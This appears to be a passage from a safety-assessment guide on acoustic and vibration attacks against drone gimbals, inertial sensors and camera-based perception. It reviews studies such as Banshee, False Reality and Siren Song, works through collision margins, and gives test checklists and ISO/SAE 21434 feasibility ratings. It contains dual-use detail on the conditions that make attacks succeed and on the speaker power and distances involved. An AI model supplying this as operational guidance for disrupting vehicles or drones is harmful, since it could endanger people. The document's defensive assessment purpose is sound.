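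The rule also applies to a camera without a gimbal if an electronic stabiliser shifts its frames. In the earlier example, a false yaw of 0.5 radians per second moved each frame by 33 pixels, nearly the 40 pixels that separate two pedestrians standing a metre apart at 50 metres. *Banshee* didn't test this case, but anyone assessing a car with electronic stabilisation should.

### Banshee in simulation

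Li and colleagues investigated whether an attacker could use sound to make a drone follow a person or vehicle of the attacker's choice. They first recorded how a gimbal of the same model as the drone's responds to sound. During an attack, a computer estimates the drone's camera view and chooses the gimbal movement most likely to shift the attacker's chosen object to where the tracker predicts the original target will appear in the image. The attacker has no access to the drone's video or software, but must know where the drone and both objects are and which way the camera points.

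The simulation combined a physics simulator with the complete software of a widely used open-source autopilot. The researchers ran 108 trials for each combination of tracker and condition, half with pedestrians and half with vehicles, in a factory, a city, a field and a racetrack. The drone flew 10 metres above pedestrians and 25 metres above vehicles. Pedestrian trials had two people 1 to 2 metres apart, and vehicle trials had two vehicles in adjacent lanes.

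A trial counted as a switch if the tracker's box contained the centre of the wrong object for at least ten frames in a row and stayed on it until the end. It counted as a loss if the box touched neither object. The table gives the share of trials that ended in a switch, then the share that ended in either a switch or a loss.

| Tracker | No attack | Strong, gusty wind | Attack, industrial drone's gimbal | Attack, consumer drone's gimbal |
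|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | 11.1% / 24% | 0% / 75% | 59.3% / 94.4% | 55.6% / 96.3% |
| UCMCTrack | 0% / 0% | 6% / 6% | 68.5% / 92.6% | 61.1% / 87.0% |
| KCF | 0% / 0% | 17.6% / 17.6% | 70.3% / 94.4% | 72.2% / 87.5% |
| SiamRPN | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 83.3% / 88.9% | 90.2% / 93.1% |
| DaSiamRPN | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 92.6% / 98.1% | 97.2% / 100% |

Across the five trackers and two gimbals, the attack caused a switch in 75.0% of trials. Li and colleagues report 93.6% for switches and losses combined, but the rows of their table average 93.2%.

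The paper calls switching without an attack negligible, but this is true of only three trackers. SORT switched in 11.1% of calm trials, and KCF in 17.6% of windy ones. Wind alone made SORT lose its target in 75% of trials, so most of its 94.4% under attack could have come from wind. An assessor who reported only the combined rate under sound would attribute to the sound failures that also occur without it. The increase in switches is much clearer, because even the weakest result under attack is 44 percentage points above the worse of that tracker's calm and windy baselines.

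Several conditions changed the attack's success:

- **Height.** Switches of pedestrian targets fell markedly when the drone flew at 20 metres instead of 10, and losses rose. Vehicles are larger, and 78.9% of vehicle trials still ended in a switch at 30 metres.
- **Position.** The attack worked best when the two objects lay along the gimbal's most responsive axis. A gimbal that responds in yaw is most exposed when they are side by side in the picture, and one that responds in pitch when one appears above the other.
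- **Spacing.** SiamRPN switched much less often when the objects were further apart, because the wrong one then fell outside its search area. SORT could still switch at larger distances.
- **Likeness.** Appearance-based trackers switched more often between objects that looked identical.
- **Duration.** One second of false motion was enough for SiamRPN, but SORT took longer.

Raising the frame rate from 30 to 60 frames a second also reduced the attack's success, most of all against appearance-based trackers, because the camera turns half as far between frames, as in the worked example. The benefit depends on the tracker processing all 60 frames. If the drone's computer can process only 25 a second, the jumps are as large as with a slower camera.

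### Why the more robust trackers switched more often

DaSiamRPN switched most often of the five trackers under the attack, even though its developers trained this version of SiamRPN to ignore similar-looking distractors. UCMCTrack, a motion-based tracker that compensates for camera movement, switched more often than the simpler SORT.

Li and colleagues explain that when the view suddenly jumps, SORT often finds no match and loses the target, while an appearance-based tracker such as DaSiamRPN searches the area where the target should be and locks on to a clearly visible person there. The total number of failures was therefore similar, but the trackers failed in different ways. With the industrial drone's gimbal, SORT lost its target without a lasting switch to another target in 35% of trials, compared with less than 6% for DaSiamRPN.

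DaSiamRPN's switch rate was 33 to 42 points above SORT's, far more than the standard deviation over three repeated runs, which was 3.5 points for DaSiamRPN and 4.5 for SORT. UCMCTrack's switch rate was only 6 to 9 points above SORT's, about the same as its own run-to-run variation of 8.2 points. It is therefore safer to conclude that its camera-motion compensation didn't prevent switching than that it made switching worse.

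Losing the target may be safer than switching to another one, because the drone's software can detect that it has no target and stop. A switch is harder to detect. The trackers' confidence was about the same before and after a successful attack, so a rule that stops the drone when confidence falls wouldn't have caught these switches. An assessor should count switches and losses separately and should not accept "robust tracker" in a data sheet as evidence about either.

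### Banshee on the bench and in flight

The physical tests used only the industrial drone. For the bench tests, the researchers set it on a platform about 1.5 metres high, filmed two differently dressed pedestrians about 3 metres apart, and ran the five trackers on a small computer connected to the gimbal camera. They either fixed a vibrating device to the gimbal's housing or sent sound through the air from a loudspeaker close below the gimbal. In the flight test, the drone hovered at about 5 metres with a vibrating device attached and used its built-in tracker. Each result comes from ten trials.

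| Tracker | Bench, device attached | Bench, loudspeaker | In flight, device attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | 60% / 100% | 60% / 100% | – |
| UCMCTrack | 80% / 100% | 100% / 100% | – |
| KCF | 70% / 100% | 70% / 90% | – |
| SiamRPN | 90% / 100% | 90% / 90% | – |
| DaSiamRPN | 90% / 90% | 100% / 100% | – |
| The drone's own | – | – | 60% / 80% |

The paper's headline real-world rates are 79.1% for target switches and 95.5% for switches and losses combined. Each is an average of eleven results, ten of them from the bench. In flight, the tracker switched targets in six of ten trials and switched or lost its target in eight. With so few trials, the true in-flight switch rate under the same conditions could plausibly lie between about 26% and 88%.

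The flight test is still the most important result, because the manufacturer's tracker switched even though the researchers knew nothing about it. It doesn't show that sound from a distance can do the same to a flying drone, because someone had to fix the device to the drone beforehand. The contact-free test took place on a bench, and Li and colleagues conclude from the similar bench results that an attacker doesn't need physical access. That holds for a drone standing still just above a loudspeaker, but they didn't test the loudspeaker on a flying drone.

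The drone was also hovering, and the trials measured where the tracking box went, not whether the drone followed the wrong person. The table of physical results has no runs without sound, so the normal error rate of the drone's own tracker is unknown. DaSiamRPN processed only 7.5 frames a second on the bench computer, which makes the jumps between frames four times as large as at 30 frames a second and may have inflated its results.

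The conference reviewers also doubted whether other gimbals would have one axis that responds so strongly, and noted that the paper doesn't fully explain how swinging motion and steady drift each contribute to a switch. Li and colleagues left crowded scenes to future work. In a crowd, it is harder to steer the tracker to a particular object, but there are more wrong objects it could attach to, so a test with two people may underestimate accidental switches.

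### How a false rotation corrupts a position estimate

Many drones and robots work out their position by combining visual odometry with an inertial sensor. The software picks out fixed points in the scene, such as the corner of a shelf, and calculates the camera's movement from how they shift between frames. The inertial sensor tracks movement between frames and during fast turns. Many such programs also build a map as they go, a method known as SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping).

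Between two frames, the software adds up the gyroscope's readings to update the machine's orientation. It then uses this orientation to separate gravity from the accelerometer's readings, and adds up what remains twice, first to get speed and then distance. An error in rotation therefore becomes an error in position. If false readings make a level robot seem to lean by an angle θ (in radians), part of gravity looks like sideways acceleration, and without correction from the camera the position error after a time t is about

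position error = g × θ × t² / 2

where g is the acceleration of gravity. For a lean of 1 degree, this gives 9 centimetres after one second and 8.6 metres after ten. A false yaw doesn't affect gravity but points the robot in the wrong direction, and a heading error of 1 degree moves its estimated position sideways by 17 centimetres over 10 metres of travel.

The camera normally corrects these errors many times a second. The correction weakens when the images are dark, blurred or show a blank wall, so a robot can tolerate less false motion in a poorly lit corridor than in a well-lit hall.

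As with blur, slow false motion does more damage than fast false motion of the same strength. If the false rotation oscillates f times a second with a peak rate ω, the calculated orientation swings by a total of ω / (π × f). A peak rate of 0.2 radians per second gives a swing of 0.7 degrees at 5 cycles a second but less than 0.1 degrees at 40.

In *False Reality*, a 2025 study of virtual-reality headsets, Jiang, Chen and colleagues tested this on recorded data. They added false rotation to the gyroscope readings, left the images unchanged and ran three well-known navigation programs on the result. The table gives the mean position error in metres.

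| Program | No false rotation | 0.2 rad/s, 5 cycles a second | 1.0 rad/s, 5 cycles a second | 1.0 rad/s, 40 cycles a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORB-SLAM | 0.149 | 0.404 | 0.300 | 0.171 |
| VINS-Mono | 0.168 | 0.517 | 0.831 | 0.286 |
| Kimera-VIO | 0.161 | 0.175 | 0.418 | 0.186 |

At its worst, the slow motion raised the errors to between two and five times their normal size, while the fast motion had much less effect. ORB-SLAM did better under the stronger slow motion than under the weaker one, and Kimera-VIO sometimes did better with false motion than without, so differences of a few centimetres mean little. Most of the root-mean-square errors in the paper are smaller than the mean errors, which is impossible for the same data, so one of the two columns is probably mislabelled.

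### Sound experiments on headsets

Headsets use the same kind of camera-inertial software as robots. Jiang and colleagues used real sound to disturb the position estimates of four headsets, succeeding in 15 to 19 of 20 attempts on each. The virtual room slid past the user at about 0.25 metres per second, and the false position remained after the sound stopped. In 15 trials, volunteers walked an average of 0.6 metres past the original edge of the headset's marked safe area, because the marked edge had moved with the false position.

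Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Siren Song*, first added constant false readings to recorded data and found three kinds of failure:

- **Offset.** In a recording of a 4-metre walk, a false sideways acceleration of 2.1 m/s² left ORB-SLAM3 about 1.1 metres off at the end.
- **Reset.** Above roughly 6 m/s² of false acceleration or 1.6 radians per second of false rotation, ORB-SLAM3 lost track of its position, started again and reported that it was back at the origin.
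- **Runaway drift.** OpenVINS, another program, doesn't restart when its estimate becomes unreliable. With 2 m/s² of false acceleration, its position drifted away without limit.

The same disturbance can thus cause a sudden jump in one robot and continuous drift in another, depending on how the software recovers from lost tracking. The error can also be in a different direction from the disturbance, as when a false forward acceleration made ORB-SLAM3's height estimate wrong.

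The timing of these failures also makes them hard to test for. The resets occurred mainly when the sound started or stopped. In OpenVINS, the estimate often looked normal during a short disturbance, but its error grew exponentially later. One possible cause is that such software continually estimates the constant errors of the gyroscope and accelerometer. It may include the false motion in these estimates and keep subtracting it after the sound ends.

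Huang and colleagues put a HoloLens 2 headset on a remote-controlled toy car, which drove forward for 10 seconds while a loudspeaker played a tone. In over 90% of runs, the headset's position jumped back to the origin. The attack had no effect when the car stood still, and it failed below about half of the loudspeaker's full volume, possibly because the camera could still correct the error. The tone caused the jumps by disturbing the accelerometer. They showed the effect of a false rotation on position only in software.

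The two studies disagree on whether a device must move to be affected. Jiang and colleagues shifted the tracked position of a headset on a mannequin's head, so movement isn't always necessary. They also disturbed a Meta Quest 3 in 15 of 20 attempts, whereas Huang and colleagues saw no clear response from that model's sensors. The studies used different sounds and loudspeakers, so a single test without a response is weak evidence that a product is safe.

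### What is known about ground, legged and warehouse robots

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have exposed the navigation cameras of a ground, legged or warehouse robot to sound. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng et al., 2026) reviews over 500 papers on the safety of robots and other machines that act in the physical world, and lists three acoustic attacks on inertial sensors, from 2015, 2017 and 2023. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) lists false inertial readings as a threat to localisation but gives the success rate only as "Variable".

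*Cybersecurity AI* (2025), a security study of a humanoid robot, lists the robot's sensors, including an inertial sensor and the RealSense D435i, the camera Huang and colleagues used for their walking recording. It cites acoustic manipulation as a known threat to some of these sensors. *HEMA* (2025), which presents a platform for hands-on experiments, describes a vehicle whose speed control becomes erratic when sound falsifies its inertial readings. The wheel-speed readings contradict the false ones, but this helps only if the software acts on the contradiction.

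*D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) used laser light to attack the lidar on a rig resembling a mobile robot, which also had an inertial sensor. Localisation failed in nearly 100% of runs with three navigation programs. The attack didn't involve sound, but it shows that an undisturbed inertial sensor doesn't necessarily prevent localisation failure when the main sensor is wrong. *SoK*, a 2025 review of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, argues that sensor fusion reduces the effect of false inertial readings on deployed systems. The low-volume attacks that failed on the HoloLens 2 fit this view, but the resets at higher volume show that the protection is limited.

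The headset results are therefore a reason to test robots, but they don't show how often robots would fail. A warehouse robot has wheel sensors and often a lidar to correct its position. Its inertial sensor sits in a heavy frame that may damp airborne sound but can carry vibration from motors and loudspeakers straight to the sensor. In a legged robot, the sensor is also exposed to the shock of every step. Some legged robots use it to keep their balance too, so a false tilt reading could disturb their walking as well as their mapping.

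### Check list for tracking and navigation

The assessor needs a reference that the sound doesn't affect, such as an external camera filming the gimbal, or floor marks that show the robot's true path. The machine's own log is not enough because it contains the false position.

| Function | Check | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Play the test sounds with the machine still and measure how the gimbal turns on each axis | Highest turning rate for yaw, pitch and roll |
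| Tracking | Compare that rate with the screening rule at the smallest expected spacing | Rate as a share of the limit |
| Tracking | Measure the frame rate of the tracker on the product's own computer | Lowest rate under full load |
| Tracking | Run two similar-looking targets along the most responsive axis, at several spacings and heights | Switches and losses, counted separately |
| Tracking | Repeat the runs without sound, in calm air and in wind | The same counts |
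| Tracking | Log the tracker's confidence through each switch | Whether it fell, and by how much |
| Navigation | Ask the supplier what the software does when it loses its position | Restart, continue on inertial readings, or stop |
| Navigation | Play the sounds with the robot standing, driving straight and turning | Largest position and heading error in each case |
| Navigation | Keep recording after the sound ends, for at least as long as a normal trip | Late jumps or growing drift |
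| Navigation | Repeat in poor light and beside a blank wall | Increase in error compared with a well-lit scene |
| Navigation | Switch off wheel sensors and lidar in turn, if the robot has them | Error with each correction missing |

If the tracker has no data on a gimbal's response, the assessor can turn the gimbal by command at the measured rates without the sound. This tests the tracker safely and repeatably, as long as separate measurements with sound show which rates and directions the gimbal can reach. For navigation, the assessor can similarly add false readings to a recorded drive and replay it through the robot's own software.

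## Follow a perception error through to a collision

A detector error in a single frame rarely harms anyone. It becomes a hazard if it lasts long enough to use up the machine's time margin, the tracker and other sensors fail to correct it, and the planner acts differently because of it. *SoK*, the 2025 survey of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles by Zhang, Luo and colleagues, traces attacks in this way across 121 papers on cars, ground robots and drones. For each attack, the researchers charted the chain from the sensor to the physical effect and rated the error at each link, for example by how continuous it is and how close to the vehicle it appears. The ratings are expert judgements. Of 15 security researchers who each checked a chart for a paper they knew, at least 90% found the charts correct or largely correct, but only 53% approved of the charts' handling of uncertainty.

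### How much time a car can lose

For a stationary obstacle on a straight road, the time that the detector can lose without causing a collision is

time that can be lost = d / v − t − v / (2a)

Here d is the distance at which the detector normally finds the obstacle, v the car's speed, t the reaction time between detection and braking, and a the braking deceleration. The formula is the time the car needs to reach the obstacle minus the time it needs to react and brake.

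Suppose the car reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s². At 50 km/h it travels 7 metres while reacting and 16 metres while braking, so it stops in 23 metres. If the detector can find a person at 50 metres, the car has 27 metres, or 1.9 seconds, to spare. The table adds a faster road and gentler braking. Wang, Luo and colleagues used the same two braking rates as their safe and maximum values in a 2023 study of stop signs.

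| Case | Braking | Stopping distance | Time that can be lost | Frames at 30 a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h, person detectable at 50 m | 6 m/s² | 23 m | 1.9 s | 58 |
| 50 km/h, person detectable at 50 m | 3.4 m/s² | 35 m | 1.1 s | 31 |
| 100 km/h, obstacle detectable at 100 m | 6 m/s² | 78 m | 0.8 s | 23 |
| 100 km/h, obstacle detectable at 100 m | 3.4 m/s² | 127 m | None | 0 |

A car that exceeds its limit still brakes, but too late. In the earlier example of a pedestrian who is missing from the object list for 2.5 seconds, the car would detect them from 15 metres away and hit them at about 35 km/h.

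The assessor can also use the stopping distance to work out where blur matters most. At 50 km/h, a vehicle can fail to detect a person at 40 metres and still stop in time if it detects them before 23 metres. At 23 metres, a false rotation of 0.5 radians per second smears the person by 23% of their width in a 10-millisecond exposure and by 69% in a 30-millisecond exposure. Cameras usually need longer exposures at night, so a sound that is harmless by day could be dangerous after dark.

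A supplier can't rely on a supervising driver to notice a hazard and brake in time, even when the hazard is visible for two seconds. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, examined crashes of Teslas using the Autopilot driver-assistance system. In 101 of 109 crashes, the hazard had been visible for at least two seconds. In a set of 135 incidents, 82% of the drivers braked less than one second before impact or not at all. These figures leave out drivers who prevented a crash, so they don't show how often supervision fails.

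### What a tracker corrects

Trackers are designed to ignore brief detection errors. A tracker adds an object only after the detector has found it in a certain number of frames, and removes it only after the detector has missed it for a longer run of frames. For a camera running at 30 frames a second, *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) cites recommended values of 6 frames to add an object and 60 to remove it.

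With these values, the tracker keeps a person's track for two seconds after the last detection, slightly longer than the 1.9 seconds that the car can lose at 50 km/h. To delete the track, an attacker has to hide the person in 60 frames in a row. If the attack has a 98% chance of hiding them in each frame, independently of the others, the chance of hiding them in all 60 is 30% (0.98⁶⁰).

Other trackers drop a missing object much sooner. Wang and colleagues list settings of 4 and 6 frames for Apollo, and 3 and 5 for Autoware, another driving system. Under Apollo's settings, an error that hides the person in 90% of frames has a 53% chance of making the tracker drop them within six frames. An assessor therefore needs the product's actual settings before giving its tracker any credit.

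If the sound starts before the person comes into view, there is nothing to remember, and the tracker has to confirm the person from the few frames that still show them. Suppose that 2% of frames do, about what was left in the 2021 road test of hiding errors, and that the tracker needs three detections in ten frames. If the frames are independent, the chance is

P(3 or more of 10) = 1 − 0.98¹⁰ − 10 × 0.02 × 0.98⁹ − 45 × 0.02² × 0.98⁸ ≈ 0.0009

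or just under 0.1% per ten-frame window. Even over all the overlapping windows in the 58 frames, it is at most about 1.5%. The car would almost certainly use up its spare time.

The independence assumption is weak because neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene with nearly the same blur, so detections come in clusters. In a five-second clip, 2% of the frames is three. If they are consecutive, the tracker confirms the person immediately, but if they are evenly spread, it never does. If all ten frames in a window always gave the same result, the chance of confirmation in that window would be 2%, over 20 times the calculated value. False motion that swings back and forth also produces a few sharper frames each time it passes through zero. The assessor should therefore replay recorded clips through the product's own tracker.

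A wrong label can also make a tracker lose an object. In a trial on recorded driving data, Zhang, Luo and colleagues changed the label of a nearby car to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker started a new track for the motorcycle and dropped the car's track, along with its movement history. The new track was too short for the software to predict where the vehicle would go next. Apollo and Autoware also use an object's type when matching detections, so errors that change an object's label deserve as much attention as errors that hide it, even when the vehicle would have to avoid the object under either label.

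A detection in the wrong place can also give an object a false speed, because the tracker calculates speed from changes in position. Jia and colleagues showed on 20 driving clips that misplaced boxes in three consecutive frames could nearly always pull a track away from its object, whereas attacks that only erased the boxes for three frames succeeded at most 25% of the time. The false track could persist for 60 frames (two seconds), while the tracker needed 6 frames (0.2 seconds) to pick up the real object again. Losing the real object for 0.2 seconds is within the limits calculated above unless the car is following closely, but an imaginary vehicle that drifts into the lane for two seconds could cause hard braking. Their attack depended on placing the boxes precisely, and blur gives little control over where boxes appear. An electronic stabiliser that shifts the whole picture could still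 produce false speeds by accident, so the assessor should check the tracker's speed estimates as well as its object list.

### False objects and unwarranted braking

A tracker that confirms real people quickly also confirms false objects quickly. In the 2021 road test, the false truck in the city lane appeared in 17.1% of frames. Assuming again that frames are independent, and that the false detections fall in roughly the same place, a tracker using the three-in-ten rule has a 24% chance of confirming the truck in each window and at least a 98% chance over the five-second clip.

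The car may then brake on an empty road. Whether the vehicle behind hits it depends on how much speed it loses. If the driver behind brakes equally hard,

distance lost to the car behind = speed lost × that driver's reaction time

At 100 km/h, a driver following one second behind has a gap of 28 metres. If the car ahead slows by 20 mph (32 km/h), a driver with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds loses 13 metres of the gap, which is frightening but doesn't cause a collision. If the car ahead stops completely, the driver would need 42 metres to avoid hitting it. A heavy truck needs a larger gap because it brakes less strongly.

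In February 2022, NHTSA opened an inquiry into unexpected braking in Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y. Its *ODI Resume* (2022) lists 354 complaints and no crashes. NHTSA closed the case on 29 June 2026, and its *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists 1,182 reports. According to *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* (2026), a news report, drivers described losing 10 to 20 mph at highway speed with nothing ahead, while the car stayed in its lane and never stopped completely. The events occurred under Autopilot, Full Self-Driving and adaptive cruise control, not automatic emergency braking. After software updates in 2022, reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. NHTSA cited a low demonstrated hazard but stated that closing the case was not a finding that no defect exists.

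Emergency braking slows a car much harder, and investigations into it include crashes. For the Honda Accord and CR-V, NHTSA counted 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that may relate to braking without cause. The inquiry covered 2.99 million vehicles, according to Quartz's *U.S. auto safety regulators expand probe into Honda Accord and CR-V vehicles*. NHTSA had counted three crashes and eight injuries when a separate inquiry into the Honda Insight and Passport began its second stage. Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo* reports that a 2023 inquiry into Freightliner and Western Star trucks had 24 crash reports, one involving a death.

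Complaint counts aren't accident rates, because many drivers never complain and publicity prompts others to do so. The cases also don't show how often vibration creates false objects. They are evidence that unwarranted braking injures people, so an assessor can't treat a false object as a safe error.

### How much the other sensors help

Lidar and radar can contradict a disturbed camera, but the result depends on the rule that combines them.

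| Design | Camera misses a real person | Camera reports a false object |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | The person is missing from the object list | The object enters the list |
| Late fusion, one sensor is enough | Lidar or radar can still report the person | The object enters the list |
| Late fusion, two sensors must agree | Lidar and radar must both report the person | The object enters the list only if another sensor errs too |
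| Early or mid-level fusion | Depends on training, so only a test can tell | Depends on training, so only a test can tell |

Suppose a car's camera misses a person in 98% of frames, its lidar misses them in 5%, and the errors are independent. If detection by either sensor is enough, the system misses the person in 4.9% of frames. If both must detect the person, it misses them in 98.1%, slightly worse than the camera alone. Requiring both is the best rule for suppressing unwarranted braking, but it gives no protection when the camera misses someone. Vibration can also make the errors dependent by shaking both sensors on the same rack.

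Researchers have rarely tested how much sensor fusion helps against attacks. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation in the *SoK* survey, only four were tested on a system that used it. In its chart of acoustic attacks on cameras, the survey assumes that the camera dominates the fused result. Most published attacks may therefore be less effective on a vehicle with several kinds of sensor than they were in tests, but nobody has measured the difference.

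A stored map can supply some of the information a car would otherwise get only from its camera. If the map marks a stop sign, the car can still stop when the detector misses it.

Complaints about Teslas rose after the company switched from radar and cameras to cameras alone in 2021, but they also rose after news of a recall for unwarranted braking that year, so the switch may not be the cause. Radar can also be wrong. Land Line reports that the truck maker Paccar recalled over 6,000 trucks because the radar software could revert to a wrong mounting position and treat objects in the left lane as obstacles.

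### How often attacks lead to crashes

The only system-level results for simulated acoustic blur come from Sahu and colleagues, who in 2026 tested two end-to-end driving systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the CARLA driving simulator. Both systems also use lidar, which the researchers left undisturbed. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each collision or traffic offence.

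| Frames blurred, at 20 a second | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| Every 11th | 36.0 | 70.0 |
| Every 4th | 18.0 | 26.1 |
| Every frame | 0.1 | 1.5 |

The penalty factors show which events produced some of the scores. A collision with a vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6 and one with a pedestrian by 0.5, so Transfuser's 36 corresponds to two collisions with vehicles, and its 18 to the same plus one with a pedestrian. Interfuser's 70 reflects a single red-light offence. These failures happened even though the lidar was undisturbed, so a system isn't necessarily safe just because it fuses sensors.

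However, the scores come from one 1.1-kilometre route, so a single event changes them a lot. Another attack in the same study added coloured stripes to the images, and Transfuser scored a perfect 100 when the stripes hit every fourth frame but 21.6 when they hit every eleventh. Both systems' results worsened steadily as blur affected more frames, so the trend is credible even if the exact scores aren't. Sahu and colleagues credit Interfuser's smaller losses to its safety controller, which limits the driving commands. The controller also made Interfuser stop needlessly and run out of time on clear images.

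*Off the Rails* (2026) tested printed patches rather than acoustic or vibration interference, but its results show how much an attack's success rate can differ from the crash rate. On one recorded drive, a patch succeeded against all four driving planners in 100% of attempts by the paper's own measure, while the collision rate of one planner, DiffusionDrive, rose from 16.7% to 33.3%. The rates quoted for that drive are all multiples of one twelfth, so they probably rest on about a dozen scenes. Over a larger set of drives, the share of DiffusionDrive's paths that came dangerously close to a collision rose from 4.9% to 22.8%.

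The second caution is that the effect of a perception error depends on how the whole system reacts. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) describes an attack that falsified data shared between vehicles, making a stopped vehicle appear to be outside the lane. In the simulator, the car braked late in four of ten runs, and in the worst it was still moving at 22 km/h with 0.1 seconds left before impact. *ReasonBreak* (2026), a study of driving models that reason in text, found that the effect on safety differed by model and type of incident. Some deviations hid one failure and caused another, so errors measured on recorded drives didn't predict the failures.

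An attack can fool a detector without changing how the car drives. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) printed stop signs with published attack patterns, measured how often detectors missed them at each distance, and used these rates in a simulation of a car with a tracker, planner and controls. The attacks hid the sign in up to 71.2% of frames on average, but the simulated car never ran a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph.

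The 71.2% is an average over nine distance bands from 4 to 45 metres. In the five furthest bands, the detector missed even an unmodified sign, so the average counted misses that the attack hadn't caused. In the range where detection could still affect the stop, the attack hid the sign in only 33.1% of frames. Wang and colleagues then redesigned the patterns for that range, and violations at 35 mph with the YOLO v5 detector rose from 0% to 100% of runs.

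The same study also tested a printed T-shirt that hides a pedestrian. The original pattern caused collisions in 0 to 20% of runs at 25 mph and 60 to 100% at 35 mph, depending on the detector, consistent with the smaller margin at higher speed. With Apollo's tracker settings, the original stop-sign attack caused violations in 20% of runs when the car braked at 3.4 m/s² and in none at 6 m/s². The simulation removed detections at random, frame by frame, so it also relies on the weak assumption that errors in different frames are independent. Real errors last for more consecutive frames and could erase a track more easily.

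These results show that an assessor can't infer a crash from a high frame-level success rate, or assume that a vehicle is safe because it has a tracker and lidar. None of these studies played sound at a vehicle that was driving itself, so whether real sound can cause a real collision remains untested.

### Drones

The same formula applies to a drone that uses a camera to avoid obstacles. A drone flying at 10 m/s that can detect a tree at 20 metres, reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 4 m/s² needs 17.5 metres to stop. It can lose only 0.25 seconds, or seven frames, before it is too late to stop in time.

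A drone that follows a person can be in danger even if it detects every obstacle, because its flight path changes when its tracker switches targets. The *SoK* survey listed acoustic attacks on a drone's tracking camera among the barely explored threats, and predicted that they would make the tracker lose its target or pick the wrong one. The *Banshee* experiments have since confirmed this for the tracker, but it is still unknown how far a drone would fly after the wrong person and what it might hit.

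Stopping usually ends the hazard for a car, but a drone that stops has to hover, which requires a constant estimate of its tilt and position. According to the survey, drones depend heavily on their inertial sensors for this, and the flight software PX4 corrects the drone's attitude 400 times a second. If sound disturbs both the camera's stabiliser and the flight sensors, the drone relies on the same false readings when it tries to stop. A drone whose position estimate drifted at 0.25 metres per second, the rate seen in the headset experiments, would reach a wall 3 metres away in 12 seconds while its software showed it holding still.

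### Robots near people

A warehouse robot is slow, but people get much closer to it. Suppose it drives at 1.5 m/s, reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 1 m/s² so that its load doesn't topple. It stops in 1.9 metres. If it can normally detect a standing person at 5 metres, detection can be delayed by 2.1 seconds and the robot will still stop in time. If the person steps out from behind a shelf 2 metres away, the delay must be less than 0.1 seconds, or about two frames.

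A person who walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s covers another 3.2 metres in the 2 seconds the robot needs to stop. Together they close 5.1 metres, so even a detection at 5 metres with no lost frames is slightly too late for the robot to stop before they meet. The person will usually step aside, but someone carrying a box may not see the robot. If the robot has a separate laser scanner that stops the wheels directly, a camera error can't cause this collision. The assessor should then confirm that the scanner covers the height and directions at which people approach, and that it keeps working while the frame vibrates.

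### When stopping is unsafe

Stopping is the usual response to a lost image, but it can create a new hazard. A car that stops in a fast lane, in a tunnel or on a level crossing exposes its passengers to other traffic. An attacker could also cause the stop deliberately. Zhang, Luo and colleagues mention, as an untested possibility, that false objects could hold a vehicle at a junction indefinitely. A drone that lands at once may come down on a road or a crowd. A legged robot needs its motors to stand, so cutting the power to protect someone nearby can drop the robot onto them. A robot arm that freezes while pressing someone against a shelf keeps them trapped.

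As part of the fallback design, the assessor should therefore decide, for each place where the machine works, whether it should stop, slow down, move away or continue on its other sensors. The answer may differ for hidden and false objects. For a car on a motorway, slowing gently when the image is bad does little harm if nothing is there and gains time if something is. The obstacle detectable at 100 metres can stay hidden for 2.1 seconds at 80 km/h, compared with 0.8 seconds at 100 km/h.

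## Rate how feasible an attack is

Assessors cannot measure how often deliberate interference occurs, so they rate how hard the attack would be. The usual method for road vehicles comes from ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for vehicle cybersecurity. It defines risk as a combination of attack feasibility and impact, according to iTeh Standards' *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering*. The standard covers only road vehicles, but assessors of drones and robots can use the same method.

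### Five factors and a total

itemis' *Attack Feasibility*, a software company's glossary entry, explains that the rating measures what an attack costs the attacker, because attackers choose the path with the least effort. The result is high, medium, low or very low. The standard offers three ways to reach it, and the most detailed grades the attack on five factors. No Magic, which makes modelling software, describes how its tool gives each grade a number based on ISO/IEC 18045, a standard for evaluating IT security, and adds up the numbers. These are the values in common use:

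| Factor | Grades and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Specialist expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 |

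A total of up to 13 points means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) notes that elapsed time includes both finding the weakness and carrying out the attack. The step from one month to six months adds 13 points, more than any other step in the table, so an assessor should justify that grade with particular care.

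### How far sound has worked

Ji and colleagues (2021) measured how much power a loudspeaker needed to make a phone's gyroscope report a false rotation of 0.5 radians per second at distances from 10 to 120 centimetres. At 1.1 metres, 10 watts was enough, which they consider within reach of an attacker with a modest budget. Their road test used 8 to 10 watts at about 10 centimetres, where the sound is far stronger than at a metre, so its success rates are weak evidence of how well the attack would work from a metre away.

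In a 2026 bench test, Li and colleagues placed a loudspeaker about 10 centimetres below a drone's gimbal, where the sound reached about 110 decibels, and found that the gimbal's movement depended strongly on the sound level. They list earlier acoustic attacks at distances from 10 centimetres to 7.6 metres. In their survey of sensor weaknesses, Xiao and colleagues put the longest demonstrated distance at 7.7 metres and note that a longer range makes the equipment less portable.

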